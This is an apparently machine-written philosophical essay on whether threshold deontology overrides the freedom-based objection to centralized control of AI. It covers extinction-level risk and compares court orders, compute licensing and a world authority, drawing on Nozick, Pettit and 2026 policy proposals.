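# Catastrophe thresholds and the freedom-based objection to centralized control of extinction-level AI risk

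## The objection to central control of AI and the exception for catastrophe

The non-domination objection to centralized control of artificial intelligence (AI) is that such control is wrong, whatever its results, because it would dominate people. Centralized control means that one government, project or international body has power over who may build or run advanced AI. A person or institution dominates people, in this sense, when it has the power to interfere in their choices and they have no control over that power, even if it is never used. The objection combines an idea from moral philosophy, that some acts are off limits even when they would do more good than harm, with an idea from political philosophy about what it takes for a person to be free.

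Many philosophers who think some acts are off limits also accept an exception when obeying the prohibition would allow a catastrophe. Some of the people who build AI think it could kill every human being, which few would deny is a catastrophe. So anyone who objects to central control for the sake of freedom but accepts the exception has a problem, because the exception seems to fit this case exactly.

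### Constraints and goals

A constraint is a moral rule that forbids a kind of act even when the act would bring about a better outcome. The standard source is Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick pointed out that a person can take rights seriously and still treat them as a goal, aiming for as few violations as possible. He called this a "utilitarianism of rights" because it keeps the utilitarian method of picking the best total and changes only what one counts. Nozick himself held that rights are "side constraints", which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing violations of rights.

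In Nozick's example, a mob enraged by a crime is about to burn and kill its way through part of a town. An official could calm the mob by knowingly punishing an innocent man. A utilitarian of rights has to punish him, because one violation of rights would replace many. If rights are side constraints, the official may not punish him, even though other people will then commit more violations. Nozick defended this view on the Kantian grounds that a person is not a resource for others to use, and that nothing the townspeople gain compensates the innocent man for what he loses.

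Critics of side constraints have long found it odd that, if violating rights is so bad, we shouldn't prevent as many violations as possible, even by committing one. Defenders reply that a constraint limits what each person may do and isn't a way to rank states of the world. This reply becomes harder to defend as the number of people harmed by respecting the constraint grows, and Nozick left open whether side constraints still hold in a catastrophe.

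### Domination and the kindly master

The idea of domination comes from republicanism, a political tradition that goes back to ancient Rome. Its best-known living defender is the Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) recounts that the Romans used *dominatio* for a slave's dependence on a master's will, and that they took the slave as the model of an unfree person, however much latitude the master allowed.

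*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) uses an example from Pettit's earlier work to distinguish freedom from non-interference. A kind master gives no orders, punishes nobody and lets his slave come and go, but he could end this tomorrow. The slave is not free, even though nobody is interfering with him. On Pettit's definition, as Hamilton reports it, one party dominates another when it has the capacity to interfere, can do so at will and with impunity, and would be interfering with choices that the other is in a position to make.

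Pettit offers a second analogy for readers who find slavery too remote. Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century historian of ideas, described freedom as a matter of how many doors are open. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit imagines that every door is open, but a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will. Anyone who walks through does so only because the doorkeeper allows it. Pettit calls this standby control and counts it as a loss of freedom even if the doorkeeper never shuts one.

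The complaint is that someone has the power at all, so evidence that they use it well does not answer it. A master who grows kinder improves the slave's life but does not change the slave's standing. Pettit borrows Berlin's point that if freedom were only a matter of getting what one wants, prisoners could free themselves by learning to like prison. It would be just as strange if slaves could free themselves by keeping the master in a good mood. A check on the power would answer the complaint. Hamilton stresses mechanisms through which people can hold the powerful to account, and uses Pettit's word "antipower" for what people would then have.

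A wise and restrained authority over AI could therefore be open to the objection despite an excellent safety record, while a clumsy one that answered to courts and voters might not be.

Pettit's idea differs from the objection in two ways. The first is that Pettit uses "domination" descriptively. He calls a power "arbitrary" when it is unchecked, and he warns against reading a value judgement into the word. He also holds that a hindrance can reduce a person's freedom and still be morally appropriate, or even welcome. So showing that central control dominates people does not by itself show that it is wrong.

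The other gap is between control over AI training and control over people's basic liberties. Pettit says that domination of any choice may be bad as far as it goes, but that it becomes clearly objectionable when it reaches the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating, moving house and managing one's own affairs. Training a giant AI model is not one of these, and hardly anyone has the money to do it. A power to refuse permission to half a dozen companies would dominate those companies in one line of business. To show that it would dominate everybody, an objector has to argue that whoever controls advanced AI also gains power over the rest of life. That may well be true, but it is a claim about technology and institutions that needs defending.

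The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit answers in the 2026 paper, shares the republican worry but thinks the main wrong is subordination rather than domination. Subordination is the ranking of one person beneath another. On Kolodny's account, only natural persons can stand in that relation, and it is close to a category mistake to say that an individual ranks below a collective body. An international agency would therefore not subordinate anyone simply by being powerful, although the people who ran it might. The non-domination objection can still apply to the agency itself, because Pettit allows that a collective agent can dominate.

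In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit, the leading defender of the republican idea, treats non-domination as a goal for the state to promote, so a measure that dominates some people could be justified if it reduced domination overall. The objection depends on a different reading of the idea, which treats non-domination as a constraint.

On the constraint reading, no one may set up or seize unchecked power over others, even to end a worse power that somebody else holds. Nozick's contrast applies here. Suppose a few companies already dominate the public through AI, and a government could end this by taking them over and answering to no one. Someone who wants to minimize domination would compare the total amount of domination with and without the takeover, while someone who accepts the constraint would say that the government may not do it.

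### The danger, and three forms of control

Extinction-level AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all human beings. The main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, lists extinction caused by misaligned superintelligence alongside geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious actors. A misaligned system is one whose goals are not those its makers intended. The other dangers are serious, but an argument for extraordinary powers based on the risk of extinction does not automatically justify using those powers against them.

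In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, gives a version of the argument that leads directly to central control. Miotti argues that engineers grow today's systems from enormous amounts of data rather than writing them line by line, so even the developers cannot see how they work. A superintelligent system would be an agent with its own objectives, able to overpower a state's security forces. Even if one scientist found a way to make such a system safe, nothing would stop another company or country from building an unsafe one. If that is right, voluntary caution is not enough, and someone must be able to stop developers who do not take care.

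Proposals differ widely on how much power that person or body would need. Three forms of control, from weakest to strongest, show the range.

Suppose a regulator shows a judge that a particular AI system is dangerous and obtains an order forbidding its release. The company can contest the evidence and appeal. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has backed a draft bill under which regulators could block a dangerous model's release. The court's power to block a release is hard to call domination in Pettit's sense, because a judge who is bound by law and whose rulings can be appealed does not act at will. Without a judge, the power to issue such an order can be poorly checked, even if the order covers only one product. Miotti describes how the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, which forced the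 company to disable both.

A licensing scheme with monitoring of computing power would forbid anyone to train a system above a certain size without a licence, and inspectors would watch the hardware to catch violators. Miotti, who wants a prohibition instead of a licence, explains why monitoring is feasible. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and most of the leading designs come from NVIDIA in the United States. The data centres draw as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images; the Federation of American Scientists used freely available images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Miotti adds that better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. To keep up, an authority would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers,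 and so more and more people, and a licensing scheme for a few giant firms would start to affect the basic liberties.

**A single worldwide authority.** Here one body decides who may build advanced AI anywhere on Earth, and can enforce its decisions against states. Existing proposals go part of the way. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce bans on large training runs and restrict research. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out the institute's draft treaty, whose stated purpose is to reduce the risk of human extinction from superintelligence. Signatories would give up developing superintelligence and stop anyone in their jurisdiction from doing so. They could impose sanctions and asset restrictions on others and, as a last resort,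 carry out narrow cyber and military operations against the facilities. The treaty would still leave enforcement with a group of states that can check one another. Under a true world authority, of the kind that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for global governance points towards, people would have no rival power to appeal to and no country outside its control to move to.

The scale leaves out whether an authority only forbids advanced AI or also builds it, which may matter more than the authority's reach. A body that only forbids superintelligence has inspectors, sanctions and perhaps bombers, which are substantial but familiar powers. A government or project that forbids everyone else from building superintelligence and then builds it would hold whatever power it gives, with no competitor. The non-domination objection is far stronger against such a monopoly than against a body that only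 enforces a ban, and people on both sides of the public debate tend to conflate the two.

### Who argued for what in 2026

In 2026, proposals of this kind reached legislatures in the United States and the United Kingdom, as *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September. A week later, more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Alex Sobel's bill for a ban, and the government answered that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that Senator Bernie Sanders's American bill is too broad, because its sponsors' own account implies that systems already in use have the traits it would outlaw. If so, a power meant for a future emergency would apply to ordinary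 products from the first day.

Miotti's June essay in *Persuasion* called for a ban inside the United States and a treaty modeled on nuclear arms control, with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against violators. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in September, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. The same month, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026). All three writers advocate the veto, and none of them wants a government to own a superintelligence.

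The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to own the AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. When readers took this for a bailout, Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing. The government would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Ackerman cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, but then wonders whether such forecasts are sincere or meant to raise share prices. The argument for nationalization does not depend on the answer. Ackerman calls nationalization "a sovereignty question" because a few people whom nobody chose hold power over everyone else's jobs,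 freedom and perhaps lives.

That is close to a non-domination argument for central control. It shows that the objection assumes nobody would dominate anybody without a central authority. If the alternative is a handful of firms that answer to their shareholders, someone who treats non-domination as a goal may prefer the state, provided that voters and courts can hold it to account. Ackerman's argument is less persuasive to someone who treats non-domination as a constraint and doubts that voters and courts can do this.

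Adam Thierer argued against government control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026 by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He opposes everything from outright government ownership to the purchase of shares, including Sanders's proposal that the public own half of the large AI companies. Three of his four complaints are about results. He predicts that officials would pick winners and innovation would slow, that firms would court politicians instead of customers, as airlines did under the Civil Aeronautics Board until economist Alfred Kahn helped abolish it, and that America would fall behind its rivals. Any of these predictions could prove false, and none would count for much against a real chance of extinction.

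Thierer's remaining complaint is that government stakes in AI firms would threaten freedom of speech, because officials would have more opportunities to put pressure on what the models say. Thierer points to the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who has threatened broadcasters' licences over coverage he disliked. A republican would consider such a broadcaster unfree even if no threat ever came, because it speaks only by permission. But Thierer argues mainly that officials are likely to abuse the power, which is still an argument about results. The pure non-domination objection, that the power would be wrong even if no official ever misused it, is rarer in public debate than the use of the word "freedom" suggests.

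OpenAI has proposed limits on AI without a central controller. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman list "individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future" among the things to preserve, and say that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. They also call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Laboratories would agree on thresholds, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. As Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the two executives did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Because the proposal omits these details, it avoids the non-domination objection,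 but it also has no answer to Miotti's careless developer. Adding them would again raise the question of who checks the checker.

OpenAI's earlier statements also combine a commitment to freedom with an exception. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI says the safer future is one where power is widely distributed, not concentrated in a few companies, governments or individuals. In *Our principles*, it expects periods when it will have to work with governments and international agencies on serious safety problems before going further, and it can imagine having to trade off some empowerment. OpenAI does not say how bad things would have to be for the exception to apply.

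### The argument in steps

Put together, the case against the non-domination objection runs as follows.

1. Centralized control of advanced AI would dominate people.
2. It is wrong to dominate people, whatever the results.
3. Prohibitions of this kind lapse when obeying them would allow a catastrophe.
4. Human extinction would be a catastrophe.
5. The risk that advanced AI causes human extinction is credible.
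6. Centralized control would reduce that risk.
7. So the non-domination objection to centralized control lapses.

The objector supplies premises 1 and 2, and the defender tries to justify central control without denying either. The argument is interesting because it is aimed at people who already care about domination.

As stated, the argument has a gap. Premise 3 covers cases where obeying the rule *would* allow a catastrophe, but premises 5 and 6 concern only a risk and reducing it, so the argument needs a further step to connect them. It also works only if "centralized control" means the same thing in premises 1 and 6, and the meaning could shift between them. If a court order against one model were enough to prevent extinction, premise 1 would be doubtful and there would be no constraint to override. If only a world authority could prevent it, premise 1 would be at its strongest, but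 the exception would also have to excuse the most serious wrong.

Premise 3 comes next, and it raises the question of how a constraint can give way without becoming a mere goal. Premise 4 leaves open how bad an outcome must be before the exception applies, although the premise looks safe. Premise 5 needs separate discussions of dangers with a known probability short of certainty and dangers whose probability nobody can reliably estimate. The discussion of premise 6 then covers the possibility that central control fails to prevent extinction, or brings a permanent tyranny of its own. The conclusion, line 7, leaves open how long the objection stays lapsed, and the history of emergency powers is relevant to that question. Premise 2 comes last, because an objector who has granted premise 3 can no longer say "whatever the results" without qualification, and may have made the whole objection depend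 on evidence about outcomes.

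## How a moral constraint gives way to catastrophe

In a footnote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks whether side constraints are absolute or whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and, if they may, what the resulting theory would look like. He then says he hopes "largely to avoid" the question.

Boaheng and Cooper, in *Robert Nozick, Libertarian?*, read the footnote as acknowledging a moral permission to break the constraints, which is more than Nozick wrote. His main text points the other way, saying that "there is no moral outweighing of one of our lives by others". If that is strictly true, a million lives do not outweigh one either, and no catastrophe could be large enough to justify breaking the constraints. Richard Arneson objects in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) that Nozick's chapter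 slides illicitly between "to some extent" and "entirely". If morality protects people only to some extent from being used for the benefit of others, a disaster might override that protection, but nothing can override it if it is complete.

Threshold deontology is the usual way to make room for an exception. Deontology is the family of moral theories that judge acts by something other than their results, and a threshold deontologist holds that the prohibitions bind until the consequences of obeying them become bad enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the example of torturing an innocent person. If the threshold lies between two lives and a thousand, the torture is wrong when it would save two others but permissible when it would save a thousand.

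Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, compares two cases. Janik discovers that nuclear devices are about to kill everyone between Washington and Boston, and he can stop them only by removing a detonator from inside an innocent bystander, who will die as a result. Leona is a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy visitor for organs. A threshold deontologist says that Janik may kill and Leona may not. Johnson uses Judith Jarvis Thomson's terms, in which anyone who acts against a constraint infringes it, and anyone who does so wrongly also violates it. To a threshold deontologist, Janik infringes the constraint against killing without violating it, while an absolutist considers every infringement a violation.

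### Fixed and sliding thresholds

The simplest version has one threshold for every kind of wrong. Let A be the harm that an infringement averts, C the harm it causes, and T the threshold. The infringement is permissible if

A − C > T.

If the threshold T were zero, the constraint would have no effect and the view would be ordinary cost-benefit analysis, while an infinite T would make it absolutism. Threshold deontology covers every value in between, and critics say that any particular figure would be arbitrary.

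Only averted harms, not benefits, count toward the threshold at which a moral constraint gives way. Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, describes the view of the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who gives more weight to averting horrors than to making people well off. On that view, the cures and wealth a government expected from building a superintelligence itself would do little to justify the project.

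In the sliding version the threshold depends on the gravity of the wrong, g, so the condition becomes

A − C > T(g),

where T(g) rises with g. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, quotes Samantha Brennan's reason for preferring this version, which is that much less has to be at stake to justify punching someone in the nose than to justify killing them.

The two versions give different results for the three forms of AI control. The numbers below are invented. One unit of harm is one death, or a loss bad enough to count as one. Suppose that each form of control would certainly avert the whole danger and, for the sake of comparison, that even a court order dominates someone slightly. The last three columns show whether the sliding version permits each form of control.

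| Form of control | Harm caused | Sliding threshold | Danger would kill 500,000 | Danger would kill 20 million | Danger would kill 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court order against one model | 100 | 10,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licensing with monitoring | 10,000 | 1 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| Single worldwide authority | 1 million | 1 billion | No | No | Yes |

A fixed threshold of 1 million deaths would treat all three measures alike, including the court order and the worldwide authority. If a danger would kill 500,000 people, the threshold would forbid all three, so a judge would have to let a company release a product that kills half a million people. If the danger would kill 20 million, the threshold would permit all three, including the worldwide authority. Lowering the threshold enough to let the judge block the product would also make the worldwide authority easier to justify.

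The fixed version has another defect for anyone who cares about domination. It distinguishes forms of control only by C, the harm they cause, and a power can dominate people without harming them. Adding domination to C would make it one more thing to weigh against the benefits, as it is for someone who treats non-domination as a goal. An objector who wants domination to work as a constraint has to put it into g, and therefore needs the sliding version.

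Even the sliding version permits all three forms of control when the danger is extinction, so it would permit a world authority where a court order would have been enough. That can't be right. The remedy is to measure A from the next gentlest option available, not from doing nothing. If licensing alone would prevent extinction, a world authority averts no further harm and fails the test. Suppose instead that licensing would prevent extinction but leave a disaster that kills 300 million people, which only a world authority could stop. The authority's extra benefit, minus its extra harm, is about 299 million, well short of its threshold of a billion. Anyone who finds that answer monstrous has a reason to lower the threshold, but the strongest form of control still doesn't get credit for all 8 billion lives just because extinction is possible.

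A sliding threshold can also rise too high. Zamir and Medina, in *Law, Economics, and Morality*, proposed using mathematical threshold functions to decide when someone may infringe a constraint. Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, doubts that moral judgement is smooth enough for this, and tests a fixed ratio on the survival of humanity. Suppose that killing ten innocent people is permissible only if it saves ten thousand, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. Then nobody may use an atomic bomb that kills 10 million innocent people and saves the whole human race of 7 billion, because the ratio is only 700 to 1. T(g) can have the same problem. If the threshold for a worldwide authority were 10 billion instead of 1 billion, no danger to the people now alive could reach it, and the sliding version would become absolutist about the gravest wrongs. A threshold deontologist who wants extinction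 to count as an exception has to cap T(g) at or below the number of people now alive.

### What happens past the threshold

On Moore's view, as Alexander reports it, a person past the threshold is "morally permitted, and perhaps required" to do what was forbidden. Johnson goes further and holds that Janik has a duty to kill the bystander. If infringing the constraint were only permitted, a parliament could vote down the one measure that would save humanity without doing anything wrong.

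When extinction is at stake, it is hard to maintain that central control is permitted but not required. People normally have some freedom not to do the most good they can, for instance by spending money on a hobby instead of on famine relief. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this freedom may plausibly give way when the consequences are awful enough. If extinction is bad enough to lift the constraint against domination, it is probably bad enough to lift the freedom not to act as well. So if the argument for central control works at all, it probably makes taking control a duty. That should make people more careful about accepting the argument, because officials are more worrying when they think they have a duty to take unchecked power than when they think they are merely permitted to.

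It is less clear how anyone should reason after crossing the threshold. The encyclopedia lists two methods, weighing outcomes straightforwardly or giving extra weight to what the agent does, but calls the matter uncertain. Cook recounts Moore's comparison of a threshold to the top of a dam. Bad consequences rise behind it like water, and they count as they rise, but nothing spills over until they reach the top. The comparison can be taken further than Cook takes it. An overflowing dam may still be standing, which could correspond to giving extra weight to what the agent does, or it may have burst, which could correspond to weighing outcomes alone.

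Suppose a worldwide authority has met its threshold and taken power. It now considers reading everyone's private messages, which would prevent another 200 deaths a year but have no bearing on extinction. If meeting the threshold removed the moral constraint entirely, the authority may read the messages as long as doing so causes less harm than those deaths. If the constraint still applies to everything else the authority does, mass surveillance is a new infringement with its own threshold, and 200 deaths a year fall far below it. Only the second reading is compatible with caring about domination, because the first would turn permission to prevent one disaster into permission to manage everything.

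Moore's later work supports the view that a moral constraint still applies even when the need to avert a catastrophe outweighs it. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), he argues that the most stringent obligation always prevails. Below the threshold, this is the obligation not to do the forbidden act, and above it, the obligation to avert the disaster. Since the method stays the same, crossing the threshold gives us no reason to stop asking whether the obligation against each new act is stronger. The objection that this view is really a form of consequentialism is a separate one.

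### What the controllers would still owe

Whether the people in charge owe anything to those they have dominated depends on how the exception for catastrophes is built into the moral theory. One option is to include it in the rule itself. In *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, Portmore points out that an absolute ban on all killing is hopeless but that a very specific ban could be absolute. His example forbids intentionally killing an innocent, unthreatening person against their will unless doing so produces at least, say, 1,000 units of good. A similar rule about AI would forbid anyone to set up unchecked power except to prevent a catastrophe. Someone who set up such a power to prevent extinction would not have infringed the rule, and so would seem to have nothing to apologize for.

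The alternative is that the constraint still applies but something stronger overrides it. Johnson insists on this because of Larry Alexander's complaint that a threshold deontologist calls people inviolable and then treats them as expendable resources once the numbers are large enough. Nozick had already illustrated this problem with the example of a borrowed tool. If the owner forbids a certain use unless the gain exceeds a set amount, the borrower is not entirely free to use the tool, but it is still a tool.

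Johnson replies by comparing Janik with Claudia, a rich entrepreneur who can save 10,000 people by giving away a million dollars that she will hardly miss. In this version, Janik's bomb would kill 10,001 people, so each of them saves a net 10,000 lives. Claudia may feel excited and proud, but if Janik felt that way about killing the bystander, we would think something was wrong with him. We expect him to hesitate, mourn and find some way to honour the person he killed. Johnson calls this "tragic-remorse", a term from Stephen de Wijze, and argues that because it is fitting, the constraint must still have some force. Cook goes further and says that an infringement past the threshold is still wrong to some degree, even though it is right overall, and that regret and reparations would not be out of place.

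Janik's regret would give the bystander little protection or comfort. Reparations are more useful, but they suit some forms of control better than others. A company that loses a product to an emergency order can be compensated for lost sales, and can receive an apology if the danger turns out to have been imaginary. Compensation for domination makes much less sense. A slave whose master pays him is still a slave, and if a worldwide authority dominates everybody, the people compensated would have to fund their own compensation. The controllers would owe them restoration, either by giving up the power or by putting it under the control of the people subject to it.

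### Refusing the exception

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six ways for a deontologist to deal with catastrophe and describes only two of them as plausible, thresholds and absolutism. *Absolutism, Utilitarianism and Agent-Relative Constraints* (Nelson 2022) roughly defines absolutism as the idea that one must never do certain kinds of acts, regardless of the consequences. The encyclopedia calls absolutism the Kantian response, because Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish".

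People normally say "Let justice be done, though the world perish" for effect. A judge who says it when convicting a popular minister does not expect the world to end. With extinction-level risk, the world could literally perish, and justice would end too, because nobody would be left to do it or receive it.

An absolutist can still reply that someone who refuses to set up a dominating authority kills no one, because the careless developer or the machine does the killing. This reply has some force, and most deontologists agree that doing harm is worse than allowing it. But Johnson uses the same distinction to explain why the threshold is *high*. To show that there is no threshold, an absolutist would need to argue that allowing harm has no weight against doing it, however many people die.

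Johnson's main argument against absolutism is that respecting people includes acknowledging everyone a choice affects, and that this acknowledgement is insincere if no number of those people could ever change the decision. Once an absolutist notices that an act would infringe a constraint, it makes no difference whether five people or eight billion will die. Johnson considers the reply that an absolutist may also feel tragic-remorse for the people he allows to die, but after an extinction nobody would be left to feel it. McMahan (2008), a determined opponent of torture, also rejects absolutism, holding in *Torture in Principle and in Practice* that the case against torture "cannot plausibly take an absolutist form".

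Elizabeth Anscombe refused to discuss such cases. She wrote, in a passage that Nelson quotes, that someone who thinks it an open question whether to procure the execution of an innocent person "shows a corrupt mind". The encyclopedia describes this position as absolutism combined with impatience. Her refusal works best where everyone can recognize the forbidden act at once, as a judge about to frame an innocent man can. Domination is harder to recognize, because an official has to deliberate to tell whether a licensing scheme would dominate people. The official must consider who could appeal, who appoints the inspectors and what else the inspectors could do with their access. Refusing to think about extinction also has the same practical result as deciding to let it happen.

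Still, Anscombe's remark reflects a sensible worry that people who spend their time working out when they would be entitled to unlimited power may come to believe the conditions have been met. Wonnell thinks constraints with thresholds are open to political abuse because people have so much latitude in deciding which acts the constraints cover and when they give way. But this is an argument from consequences, and Anscombe would not have wanted to rest the case on it.

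Bernard Williams held that situations of moral horror are beyond morality, and even beyond reason. In such cases, according to the encyclopedia, we just act, and Williams expects us to do what we have to. Portmore explains how this could be consistent with a strict constraint. If morality doesn't apply to a situation, an act in that situation is neither permissible nor impermissible, just as a chair is neither. The legal philosopher Charles Fried held a similar view of extreme cases. A better-known related idea is Michael Walzer's "supreme emergency", in which a nation facing destruction may break the rules of war.

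Applied to AI, Williams's view prevents objectors from saying that central control would be wrong in the face of extinction, and defenders from saying that it would be justified. "We just act" may describe a person with seconds to decide, but a treaty takes years to draft, and its drafters need moral reasons to decide how much power to give to whom. If these decisions are beyond morality, nobody can complain afterwards that the authority took more power than it needed, or claim that it owes anyone anything.

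The next proposal judges the act separately from the person, so torturing one person to save a thousand would be wrong, but the torturer would deserve praise. The encyclopedia objects that this doesn't help anyone who has to choose, since it leaves open whether to avoid the wrong or seek the praise. A president deciding whether to sign a treaty creating a world authority would learn only that signing is wrong and that good people would admire it. Republicans have a further reason to dislike this answer, because admiration for people who hold unchecked power helps keep their subjects content with it.

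Other philosophers say that *moral* reasons forbid the act, but that all reasons taken together support it. On this view, the non-domination objection would be correct but would not change what anyone should do.

### Could a defender of non-domination be an absolutist?

Absolutism about non-domination is consistent if non-domination is a constraint, but not if it is a goal, as it is in Pettit's *Republicanism*. Whether absolutism is also believable depends first on how the absolutist describes the forbidden act. Nelson quotes Nicholas Denyer's definition, on which an act is wrong if it fits a certain description, whatever other descriptions also fit it. Denyer's example, "dismembering a baby", is narrow and hard to mistake. "Giving someone unchecked power" covers much more, including giving it to a ship's captain in a storm or to a health officer who can quarantine a village without appeal.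 An absolute ban on all of these would be silly, and few republicans would want it.

Nozick's own grounds for constraints also apply less well to extinction than to the mob that wants an innocent man punished. That man gets nothing in return for his sacrifice, but an authority that prevented extinction would save the lives of the same people it dominated. Nozick recognized that using force on people for their own benefit was a different case, and said that a ban on it would need a further argument, based on the fact that each person has a life of their own to lead. That fact is a good reason to let people risk their own lives, but a weaker reason to let one company risk everybody's.

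Portmore's account of using people supports the same point. On this account, people are treated as mere means only if they are used without their consent when they could reasonably refuse it. If someone gives Juan a severe headache to spare several others a mild one, Juan can reasonably refuse. If the headache saves the others from being killed, he apparently can't, because each of them has so much more at stake than he does. The owner of an AI company who loses one line of business so that everyone else can live is like Juan in the second case, so a narrow veto may not infringe a Kantian constraint at all. A worldwide authority is harder to judge, because everyone would lose something much more important than a line of business.

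A constraint against domination exists for the sake of people who have choices to make. If respecting it kills all of them, nobody is dominated, but only because nobody is left. Someone who merely wanted to minimize domination would have to call that a complete success. An absolutist would not, but must accept everyone's death as a consequence of doing right. Some people would sincerely prefer to die rather than live under a master. They are entitled to that preference about their own lives, but a refusal to act would impose it on eight billion others, including every child.

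An absolutist could fall back on a much narrower and far more plausible ban, on giving anyone *permanent* and unchecked power over *everyone's* basic liberties. This ban would still allow court orders, and licensing schemes if the people running them could later be removed, so it would not get in the way of preventing extinction as long as those measures were enough. If they were not enough, the absolutist would have to say either that permanent tyranny is worse than extinction, which is a claim about outcomes, or that it does not matter which is worse.

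## How bad the outcome must be

Threshold deontologists must say how bad an outcome has to be to justify an exception. Absolutists avoid this question by refusing all exceptions, but they must then accept even catastrophic outcomes. Larry Alexander and Michael Moore, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology, disagree about whether thresholds make sense. They agree that the hardest problem is explaining why the threshold for torturing an innocent person should be a thousand lives instead of nine hundred or two thousand.

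### The charge of arbitrariness

Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, imagines terrorists who will kill their hostages unless you murder someone. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one, Act 2 is murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400, which saves a planeload. A threshold deontologist thinks that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is permissible. According to Ellis, that seems to commit them to four claims:

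1. At some number of lives saved, the murder stops being wrong.
2. Any choice of that number is arbitrary.
3. That number marks the difference between right and wrong.
4. The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

These claims can't all be true. A threshold deontologist could try to reject the second, but Ellis defends it by comparing murder with speeding. A driver who breaks the speed limit to get a heart-attack patient to hospital has an excuse. People may disagree about how good an excuse has to be, but they know how to argue about it, because speed limits and the dash to the hospital both serve to protect life and limb. A deontologist, however, says that murder is wrong in itself and not because of its results, whereas the hostages' deaths matter as results. Ellis thinks the wrongness of murder and the badness of those deaths are incommensurable, meaning that they can't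 be weighed on a common scale.

He is impatient with the reply that a wise person would simply judge each case, because he wants to know what that judgement would be based on. He also does not think that there is a right number that happens to be unknown. Someone who believes that a foetus becomes a person at a precise but unknown moment may be wrong, but there could at least be hidden facts about persons. It is hard to imagine a hidden fact that would make 27 deaths enough but not 26.

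Alexander argues that a precise threshold would cause problems even if someone found one. Cook quotes several of his cases, which all assume that torturing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least 100 lives. In one, a terrorist has hidden a bomb with 99 hostages. The police have his innocent mother and could make him talk by torturing her, but that would save only 99 lives. So they lure a man in a wheelchair close to the bomb. Now that 100 people are in danger, the police may torture the mother, and everyone else is saved. The man in the wheelchair may even be better off, because the blast might have injured him where he was before.

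Cook answers that luring the man was itself impermissible. That is surely right, but the threshold deontologist can also explain why the trick fails. The whole plan saves 99 lives compared with leaving both the man and the mother alone, because the hundredth person was in no danger of death until the police endangered him.

A government can do the same with AI by paying for a reckless attempt to build superintelligence and then citing the danger as its reason for taking control of every other laboratory. Judged as a whole, this plan gets no credit for preventing deaths that the government could have prevented by not paying for the project. But once the danger is real, everyone's life is at stake no matter who is to blame, and somebody may have to take control, preferably somebody other than that government.

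Judging the whole plan works less well in another of Alexander's cases. A terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in different places, which is enough to permit the police to torture his mother. He then reveals where one hostage is. Only 99 are still in danger, so it seems that the police have to stop, having tortured a woman to save one life. Cook replies that they should continue, because saving all 100 justifies the torture from start to finish. But then a second police force that faces the same 99 hostages and has not yet tortured anyone may not begin, while the first may continue. The only difference is that the first force has already tortured the woman, which is a strange reason to let it torture her more.

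### Vagueness, and what kind of reason a constraint is

These puzzles depend on a sharp threshold, and the usual reply is that the threshold is vague. No particular number of hairs separates a bald man from a hairy one, yet some men are certainly bald. Likewise, there may be a threshold in Ellis's series even if no one can name the last wrong act. The murders might become gradually less wrong until they are not wrong at all.

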